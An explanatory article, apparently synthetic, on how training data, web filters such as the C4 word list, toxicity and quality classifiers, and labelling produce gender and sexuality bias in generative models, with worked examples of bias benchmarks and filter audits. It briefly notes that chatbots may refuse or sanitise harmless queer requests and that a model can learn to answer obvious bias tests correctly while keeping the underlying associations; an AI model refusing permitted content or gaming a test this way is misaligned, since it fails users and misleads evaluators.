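# Changing training data and labelling to reduce gender and sexuality bias in generative models

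## How data and labels give a generative model its bias about gender and sexuality

Generative models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce new text or images on request. How they portray women, men and LGBTQ+ people depends on their training data and on labellers' judgements, rather than on rules written by engineers. The training data consists of billions of words and captioned pictures that people mostly made for other purposes. Labellers are people whom companies pay to mark text, images or answers as good or bad. Stereotypes, insults and gaps in the data or the labels tend to reappear in the model's output.

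Developers and researchers have tried to reduce this bias by changing the data and the labels, for instance by deleting hateful text or adding text about people who are underrepresented in the data. Some of these changes have worked, but others have done harm, partly because text that insults gay people shares many words with text that gay people write about their own lives, and a crude filter removes both.

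### How a model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A text model processes a very large collection of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability.

Suppose that in the training collection, "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" 90% of the time and by "he" 10% of the time. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the rest, the average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. A model that minimizes this penalty therefore reproduces the imbalance. A program that always outputs the model's most probable word exaggerates the imbalance, because it writes "she" every time.

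Language models learn rare words less well than common ones. Zhou's *Queer Bias in Natural Language Processing* cites a count of English Wikipedia that found 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use. Most of those 4,500 referred to an organisation called Xe. Image models have a similar problem. Many of them learn to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a caption. If nearly all the pictures captioned "couple" show a man and a woman, the model will produce a man and a woman by default when asked for a couple.

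People can choose the sources of the training data, or use a blocklist (a list of forbidden words) or a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for how insulting, hateful or sexual it is) to remove pages. They can also rewrite sentences, or make some examples count more than others in training.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand well-written answers. Here the developer can add text by the people concerned or swap the gendered words. Many chatbots then learn from preference data, pairs of answers in which a labeller has marked the better one. Training raises the probability of answers like the marked one. If labellers consistently mark down anything that touches on sexuality, the model will also become less likely to discuss harmless queer subjects, even though nobody asked for that. Developers can also intervene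 by changing the labelling guidelines, the written instructions that labellers follow.

Labels also affect a model before pretraining, when toxicity classifiers filter its data. These classifiers learn from examples that people labelled. If someone marked "I am a proud lesbian" as sexual content, a classifier trained on that label can help remove similar sentences from the pretraining data of a model the labeller may never have heard of.

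### Kinds of harm

The word "bias" covers several different failures, and a cure for one can worsen another.

A stereotyped portrayal ties a group to a fixed trait. *Gender trouble in language models*, an audit of 16 models and 110 illnesses, found that many models associated physical illnesses with men and mental illnesses with trans and gender-diverse people, and to a lesser degree with women. Models can also produce cruder, hateful output. Zhou recalls that a script GPT-3 generated for a 24-hour video stream described being transgender as a mental illness and trans people as a danger to society.

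Misgendering means referring to a person with words that do not match their gender. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite texts in a new style in April 2025. In one text, Eli Thompson was cooking dinner for "the husband"; GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", turning a probable gay man into a woman. Misgendering stayed below 5% when the original text used "he" or "she". When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gender, which followed the stereotype.

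Erasure is the loss of a group from the data or the output. Ball (2026), in *AI is making the world straighter*, asked ChatGPT ten times for a photo of a happy couple kissing on holiday and got ten couples who looked straight. This illustrates erasure well but is weak evidence of it, because if one couple in fourteen were same-sex, ten straight couples in a row would still turn up about half the time. More oddly, the man stood on the left and held the camera in all ten photos.

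A model may refuse or sanitise harmless queer content. For example, if a parent asks for a bedtime story in which a prince marries a prince, the chatbot might decline or make the princes good friends. Classifiers are a plausible cause. Zhou cites research in which automated moderation systems rated drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists.

### Pairs of sentences

Studies of data changes often measure stereotyping with a paired-sentence score. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write sentences about disadvantaged groups and then change only the words that identify the group. One sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its pair has "male" instead of "female". The researchers kept 1,508 pairs and counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

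Only the words that both sentences share enter the sum. Otherwise "John" would beat "Shaniqua" simply by being a commoner name. Take the pair "Women are bad at maths" and "Men are bad at maths", with invented log-probabilities from a model that reads from left to right:

| Shared word | After "Women" | After "Men" |
|---|---|---|
| are | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| bad | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| at | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| maths | −2.4 | −3.2 |
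| Sum | −9.2 | −10.2 |

The sum for "Women" is higher by 1.0, so the model assigns the insult about 2.7 times as much probability for women as for men (e^1.0 ≈ 2.7). The pair counts as one stereotyped preference. If 62 out of 100 pairs show a stereotyped preference, the score is 62%. A score of 50% means no preference overall.

Nangia and colleagues tested three models that fill in blanks. BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%. On sexual orientation, the three scored between 65.5% and 70.2%, but there were only 84 pairs, so chance alone could move a score by five or six points.

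An overall score of 50% can hide large biases in opposite directions, because it counts which sentence in each pair is more probable and ignores the size of the difference. A model can score 50% if its two sums are nearly equal in every pair, with small differences in each direction. A model that is misogynistic in half the pairs and misandristic in the rest, making the insult twenty times as probable about one gender each time, also scores 50%. Nangia and colleagues anticipated this and added that an unbiased model should also show differences close to zero. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023) found the same problem in a different kind of test. Most models had a low aggregate score on both an old and a new set of questions, but the separate errors for and against the stereotype were about ten times larger on the new set.

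Averages across models mislead in the same way. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a translation of *WinoQueer*, a set of sentence pairs that Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) drew from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. Anti-trans scores ranged from 11.8% for GPT-2 to 96.2% for BLOOM-560m. Both scores are far from neutral, but the average across all eight models was an unremarkable 64.6%.

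Comparing a single pair of sentences can show a bias in the wrong direction. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to "good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". The log-probabilities per token were −3.15 and −2.82, so the model seemed to associate girls with being good at maths. But for "bad at math" they were −3.26 and −2.78, which would associate girls with being bad at maths too. The model gives higher probabilities to such sentences in general when they begin with "Girls". Subtracting the second gap from the first removes this general tilt and leaves −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, a slight association of boys with being good at maths. This matches the old stereotype and is the opposite of what the first pair suggested. Across nine model configurations and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes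 produced this kind of contradiction.

The quality of the test sentences is also a problem. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a review that judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples admissible. These tests also measure how probable a model finds a sentence, but a chatbot may give an offensive sentence a high probability and still never write it.

### Questions with "unknown" as an answer

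Question-answering tests come closer to what a user sees. *BBQ* (2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of 58,492 examples, each with a short context, a question and three possible answers. In an example written in the style of the benchmark, a girl and a boy have just left a maths exam, and the question is "Who is bad at maths?" The right answer is "unknown" because the context contains no evidence either way. A longer version adds that the boy could not solve a single problem, which makes him the right answer. A companion question, "Who is good at maths?", is included so that naming the boy there also counts as a stereotyped answer.

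The bias score is twice the share of stereotyped answers among those that name somebody, minus one. *MASCRDM* (2026) explains that the score for ambiguous contexts is then multiplied by the error rate, because a model that rarely guesses does little harm by guessing badly. For example, suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 80 correct "unknowns", 15 stereotyped guesses and 5 guesses the other way. Its error rate is 0.2, so its score is (2 × 15/20 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that guessed every time, with the same three-to-one ratio, would score 50.

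Opposite biases can also cancel out in this test. A model that answers "unknown" to every question gets a perfect score on the ambiguous half, so that score means little without the model's accuracy on the questions that do have an answer. The larger problem is that the questions are obviously a test for prejudice, and a model can learn to answer them correctly while keeping the underlying associations.

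*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. When asked directly, the models showed no bias and affirmed that transgender and cisgender (non-transgender) patients deserve equal treatment. But when told to sort words between "transgender" and "cisgender", they mostly put the negative ones with "transgender". The researchers then had the models give a single medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender, and repeated the test with the patients' order reversed. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health care, while most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology.

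Some of this gap may reflect the fact that most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, and a forced choice makes a small preference look large. But a trans man can need the appointment just as much. When the researchers added equally urgent symptoms, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

### Scoring free text

Researchers use classifiers to measure bias in prose, which is most of what chatbots write. They give the model openings such as "The gay man worked as" and "The straight man worked as", collect hundreds of continuations, and run each through a classifier that labels how it portrays the person. A continuation that portrays the person badly is labelled "negative regard". If 30% of the continuations about gay men and 12% of those about straight men are labelled this way, the gap is 18 percentage points.

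Regard differs from sentiment, which is the general mood of a text. The sentence "Everyone cheered when they threw the lesbian out" has a positive mood but shows a woman whom the crowd despises. Kotek and colleagues describe related tests that score completions for sentiment, toxicity and gendered wording. Zhou cites one such analysis in which 13% of the completions about queer people attacked their identity.

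The method's weak point is its classifier. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse will penalize a factual sentence about discrimination, and a model may then improve its score by saying less about gay people. The openings also name the group, so the method cannot detect whether a model leaves the group out when the prompt doesn't mention it. To detect that, researchers have to leave gender unspecified in the prompt and count who appears in the output.

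### What chatbots produce about trans people

The British LGBTQ+ news publisher QueerAF put 168 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and got 504 answers. The questions came partly from a reader survey and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics (Parsons, 2026, *Revealed*). Of the answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term.

That headline figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer needs only one term to be counted, and any competent answer about hormones or the Equality Act will contain one. The count would be more informative alongside the same count for another group. Individual answers are better evidence. For example, a question about what "non-binary" means could return a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex.

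The results in QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) were better than QueerAF had expected. The researchers rated four in five answers as fully accurate, but coded a third as containing something acutely harmful. Their main complaint is about balance. QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) describes Claude's answer on whether trans women endanger other women in public toilets. Claude called the risk statistically negligible, then presented the matter as highly contested, with campaign groups on each side.

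QueerAF considers this false balance, but a reader closer to the groups on the other side would call it a fair account of an ongoing dispute in British law. People also disagree about the Cass Review, the 2024 review of England's gender services for young people, which appeared in about a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms. QueerAF calls it widely discredited, while NHS England accepted its recommendations, and measuring accuracy won't settle which view a chatbot should reflect.

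An earlier paper, *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, tested two models, which Northeastern University (2026) names as ChatGPT and Llama, on real questions about trans identity from Quora. Most answers were not transphobic, even when the question was, but some were highly transphobic. Open hostility towards trans people seems to be the exception in these chatbots, which is compatible with the subtler associations that Hirsch and colleagues measured.

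### Missing female characters

The clearest recent evidence about women comes from stories about talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. The study covered seven animals, including a bear and a rabbit, and 23,800 stories. The researchers used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal, and checked its results against 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

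The animal had no specified gender in 57.2% of the stories, was male in 40.6% (9,673 animals) and was female in 2.2% (513). An earlier survey gave 1,327 people almost the same task. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows the number of male characters per female character.

| Author | No gender | Male | Female | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
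| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | about 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| People surveyed | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3 |

The human stories were all about the river and came from readers of a data-journalism site, so they are hardly representative of people in general. In their own river stories, the models made 31.6% of the animals male and 2.8% female, a ratio of about eleven to one. They wrote fewer male characters than people did, and far fewer female ones. The models also wrote almost no non-binary characters. Two of their 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, compared with 3% of the human stories, according to Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent': AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids' Stories*.

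Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender to prevent bias, and that the models write fewer female characters as a result. The results for cats are consistent with this. People made cats female more often than any other animal, but in the river stories the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, compared with 52.7% in the human versions.

Differences between the models fit the neutrality explanation less well. OLMo3 avoided gender more than any other model and came closest to the human ratio, while GPT-5.1 avoided it least and had 36 males for every female. GPT-5.1 was also more skewed than the older OpenAI model. If avoiding gender were the only cause, the models that avoided it most should be the most skewed. Something else in the data or later training must be pushing the models towards "he", and with largely proprietary models, researchers "can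 only poke at them from the outside", as Walsh told reporters.

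## Screening web text for offensive words: the C4 corpus and the filters that followed

Most pretraining text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot every month or so. The raw pages include pornography, abuse, adverts and broken fragments, so developers filter them before training. In 2019 and 2020, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google filtered the April 2019 snapshot to make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and trained the language model T5 on it. One of their filters used a list of offensive words, which removed a lot of pornography but also a good deal of ordinary text about gay people.

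### One word removes a page

A blocklist, the simplest kind of filter, discards a whole page if it contains even one word on the list. The number of matches and the words around them make no difference, so the filter discards a clinic's advice on safe sex as well as a pornographic story.

The C4 list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photos. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to filter its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. It chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it admitted that the answer is subjective. This is a poor test for training data. A photo site has good reason not to suggest "sex" unprompted, but a model that has to answer questions about contraception needs training text that discusses sex.

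Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 both with and without the list, so its effect can be calculated. The other filters, which remove text such as very short pages and pages that aren't in English, left 395 million pages. The list then removed 30 million of these, or 8%, but they held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens and the average surviving page about 430, as expected, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

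The list also affected T5's vocabulary. Raffel and colleagues built the model's English tokens from the cleaned text, which no longer contained the listed words. As a result, T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### What the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

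They then searched for 22 patterns covering identity terms such as "women", "transgender" and "Muslims", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal. To get this score, they divided the share of pages containing the term that the list removed by the share of all pages that it removed, then took the logarithm. The list removed about 8% of all pages, so if it removed 40% of the pages containing a term, the ratio would be 5 and the score about 1.6 (the natural logarithm of 5). A term with no connection to removal would score 0.

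The terms with the highest scores were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", ahead of every racial and ethnic term. The presence of "heterosexual" suggests that the list catches pages that discuss anyone's sexuality. But straight people seldom need to name their orientation, so most of the pages lost this way are about everyone else. The filter can remove a page about same-sex marriage because of the word "sex" alone, if it treats the hyphen as a space.

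Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and another 50 that mentioned "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. Because the samples were small, the true shares could be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

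Most of the removed pages that mentioned lesbians were sexual or offensive, and a developer who wants to keep pornography out of a chatbot could accept losing the rest. But if much of the web text about lesbians is pornography, the harmless pages are the most important ones to keep for training, and the blocklist removes them too. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all. They add that hateful text often contains no listed word, so the list also misses much of what it is meant to remove.

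### Scoring the text instead

A toxicity classifier replaces the yes-or-no match with a score. In a simple version, training gives each word a weight, positive if the word appeared mostly in comments that labellers marked as toxic and negative if it appeared mostly in the others. The program then adds up the weights of the words in a new sentence, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and removes the sentence if that number is above a threshold.

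For example, a program might give "lesbian" and "sex" a weight of +2 each, give all other words 0, and start every sentence from −3. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps "The lesbian couple got married", whose sum of −1 converts to 0.27 (1/(1 + e^1)), and removes "A sex education class for lesbian teenagers", whose sum of +1 converts to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps both. The developer's choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the weights. Larger classifiers take word order and context into account, but they also learn their labellers' habits.

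A quality filter keeps text that resembles a reference source the developer considers good, rather than looking for harm. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. It then used the classifier to score the rest of the crawl and favoured the pages that most resembled the reference sources.

Another version uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The developer trains a small model on Wikipedia alone and runs it on each page. If the model gives the words of an encyclopaedic page an average probability of 1 in 50 (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 50. A chatty blog post full of slang might reach 900, and the filter would drop it. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a filter keeps whatever matches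 the text its model was trained on. Here, "quality" means similarity to Wikipedia, which is written differently from the way most people write about their lives.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested quality filters and language detectors on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They did not measure gender, because people seldom state it on these pages and a program could easily get it wrong, but some of their results are still relevant to it. When they removed the tenth of pages that a Wikipedia-trained classifier scored lowest, they lost 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of those by people who used "mama", about twice the average rate. The same classifier favoured pages by sopranos, conductors and composers.

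A topic group with the keywords "fashion, women" was among the five most heavily removed groups for seven of the ten filters. When Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages in such groups, they found lists of product names and specifications. Much of the removed text was therefore shop catalogues rather than writing by or about women.

### Which filters developers use

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Many developers combine several of them.

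| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collects pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3, Mamba |
| Quality filter | Keeps pages that resemble a reference source | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
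| Rules | Removes text that contains listed words or breaks other simple rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Removes listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose sources or label text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Follows the developer's own policy, often with little detail | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The table leaves out the most common case, in which a developer's report mentions no such filter. This was true of the reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, though their developers may still have used one. Other reports gave little detail. Google's report on Gemini says only that the team "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open over time, after a short period around 2021 when several published their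 filters and data. The newest models in their survey date from late 2024, so it doesn't show what developers filter today. Because developers disclose so little, outside researchers test filters from open projects, such as C4 and the Dolma dataset behind OLMo, and have to guess how far the results apply to the models most people use.

Address blocklists avoid the main fault of word lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that blocks 4.6 million web domains, then scores the remaining addresses by the listed words they contain, giving worse words more weight. This step wouldn't remove an article about lesbian health on a newspaper's site because of words in its text, since it checks only the address. But what gets removed depends on who compiled the addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) relies on a list of about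 3.7 million adult addresses that schools commonly use to control internet access. The list includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. Blocking a whole network may make sense for a school, but doing so in a training corpus also removes everything else people wrote there.

### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters directly by running them on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names, then looked up each name in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to get the person's gender and origin. They classed people as "post-colonial" if they came from formerly colonised countries or belonged to certain ethnic minorities in the West. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, only 21.5% of which were of women.

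The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the percentage of the remaining mentions that were of women.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 21.4% |
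| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 21.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 21.4% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, and two of the three classifiers had an even larger ratio. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and classifiers systematically make women less visible in the data. The ratios support this (except for Perspective, where the difference is negligible), but the effect on women's share of mentions is small. The C4 list lowered that share by about a third of a percentage point, while the quality filter based on Reddit links raised it by more than three points because it removed so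 many more men. Women's low share before any filtering, 21.5%, is therefore a bigger concern than the effect of the word lists and classifiers.

Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as men in general. So part of the gap between women and men exists because the filters worked as intended, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad.

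Other removals are harder to defend. The most frequent matches for the C4 list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably the name Dick. The Hatebase list is meant to catch hate speech, but one of its five most frequent matches was "married to". The classifiers also disagreed with each other. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

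Quality filters slightly increased the proportion of toxic sentences in the data, because they kept toxic sentences more often than ordinary ones. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about nine in ten of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged (90.5% in one part of the paper and 93.5% in another). The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

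The method has no category for LGBTQ+ people, and it only covers people famous enough to be on Wikipedia. The focus on famous people may explain why quality filters seem to favour women here but disadvantage mothers in *AboutMe*. A page about a well-known actress probably reads more like news or an encyclopaedia than a mother's blog does.

### Transgender people and women in the 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, did include transgender people. It tested four filters and three guardrail models, which are used long after pretraining to label a finished chatbot's answers, and the requests it receives, as safe or unsafe. The researchers took sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin and measured what percentage each system flagged.

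| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Filters* | | | | |
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *Guardrails* | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

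Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag harmless text about marginalised groups too often. The guardrails fit this pattern consistently, but among the filters only the C4 list clearly does. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which the researchers attribute to a lack of anti-trans slurs on its list, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

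The percentages are also much higher than they would be for the web as a whole, because the researchers calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged. This is why the C4 list flagged about half or more here but removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions in the earlier test. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in this set, not 76.8% of everything people write about them.

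This selection can create a gap by itself. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, the C4 list might flag 200 of each, while the other filters flag another 60 of the transgender sentences and another 210 of the cisgender ones. Among all flagged sentences, the list's rate would then be 200 out of 260 (77%) for transgender people and 200 out of 410 (49%) for cisgender people. These rates almost exactly match the published figures, even though the list in this example flags both groups equally often.

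The guardrails were not used to choose the sentences, but the choice may still have skewed their results, which agree with the C4 list's far more than with the other filters'. If more of the transgender sentences entered the set because of sexual words, the guardrails would flag more of them for the same reason.

If every sentence in the set had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%. They add up to 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions and for men. Some sentences must have entered the set another way, perhaps through a different threshold for one of the classifiers, but the paper does not explain how.

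The gaps may still be real. The evidence is stronger for women, because the 2025 test counted all mentions of named people and still found that the C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. Neither study has a comparable figure for transgender people. Getting one would require running the filters on every sentence that mentions transgender people, including those that no filter flags.

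### Would people remove the same sentences?

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. The researchers illustrate such disagreements with a sentence that praises two fictional characters, "a blonde baby dyke" and an African-American drag queen.

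Two student annotators are very few for a judgement on which people differ so much. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but both answered "keep" so often that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance (calculated from the published agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 500 sentences were also not a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included more cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the doubtful ones. The students would probably have removed a larger share of a random sample of flagged text.

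Text judged "would keep" also isn't necessarily harmless. One sentence that the guardrails flagged advertises call girls in Hyderabad, and it became an example of text worth keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Many developers would delete that advert without hesitation.

This helps to explain why the result looks so different from the C4 audit, in which most of the removed pages that mentioned lesbians were sexual or offensive. Dodge and colleagues judged whole pages by their content, whereas the students judged single sentences and considered what would be lost by removing them. A page can be pornographic even if most of its sentences, read alone, are not. Both studies found that filters remove harmless text about these groups, but the 88.5% figure is too uncertain to establish how much.

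The filters missed things as well. MD-Judge found 2,948 sentences with toxic or demeaning content that all four filters had passed.

### Queer slang and the quality filter

Most of the criticism so far concerns word lists and toxicity classifiers, because they target offensive language. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) found signs that the quality filter may exclude more queer language than either of these. The researchers collected 3,405 sentences that use queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 terms such as "throw shade" and "drag family". They judged every sentence harmless, and 33 volunteers of various genders and sexualities checked a sample.

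They first ran toxicity classifiers on the sentences. The Dolma classifier labelled 7.8% of them toxic, and a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate labelled 31.2% toxic. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but drag slang such as "throw shade" could score just as high. Much of this slang comes from Black and Latino communities, and the C4 list also removed a disproportionate share of these communities' English. Dodge and colleagues found that it discarded 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English.

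A separate test on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences shows the trade-off in choosing either classifier. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 116 of 395 | 25 of 395 |
| HateBERT (implicit hate) | 316 of 395 | 121 of 395 |

The Dolma classifier leaves most queer slang unflagged, but it also misses about seven in ten harmful sentences. The other classifier flags most of the harmful sentences, but also almost a third of the harmless ones.

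Veloso and colleagues then asked which of Dolma's filters could explain why a model handles some slang terms poorly. They measured how well a small OLMo model trained on Dolma predicted the sentences for each term, in bits per byte. This is how improbable a text is under the model, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes, so a lower number means better prediction. They compared these numbers with the scores Dolma's filters gave the same sentences. Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with prediction, but quality scores did. The lower the quality score of a term's sentences, the worse the model predicted them.

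The quality filter may have removed text containing these terms, so that little of it reached the model's training data. The researchers suggest that quality filters "might be" responsible, but they did not count how many pages with each term the filter had removed. The correlation could have another cause. Slang tends to occur in short, informal and unusual sentences, which a quality filter would score low and a language model would predict poorly even if the filter had removed none of them. Separating the two explanations would require training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then comparing how well each predicts the slang.

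If Veloso and colleagues are right, developers have been focusing on the wrong filters. A developer could drop the C4 list, choose a cautious toxicity classifier, and still lose much of what queer people write to a filter that doesn't screen for offensive language. The 2025 comparison makes this plausible, since the quality filters it tested removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, while the toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%.

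## Training language models on text screened for toxicity: what changes in their output

Researchers compare models trained with and without a filter, usually one for toxicity, because counting the removed text doesn't show how its absence affects a model. The models trained on filtered text produced less abuse but were also worse at predicting text about women and minorities, and somewhat worse at recognising hate speech.

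### Less toxic output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All four used C4, which the word list had already filtered. One model trained on the whole corpus. For the other three, the researchers scored every document with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and removed those that scored above a threshold.

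They then gave each model openings from web pages and sampled 25 continuations of each opening. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Highest score allowed in training text | Documents kept | After toxic openings | After harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

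These percentages look high because an opening counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all harmless openings were equally likely to produce toxic text, 44% would mean that about 2.3% of continuations were toxic, and 17% would mean about 0.7%. Human raters also judged the filtered models to be less toxic.

The mildest filter achieved about half of the total improvement on toxic openings while removing 15% of the documents. The strictest removed 78%, although only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, so most of the removed text was probably harmless. The resulting model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. When guessing the last word of a passage, it was right 34.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model of the same size. Without a model trained on a random 22% of C4, it is hard to tell how much of this damage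 came from losing toxic text and how much from losing text of any kind.

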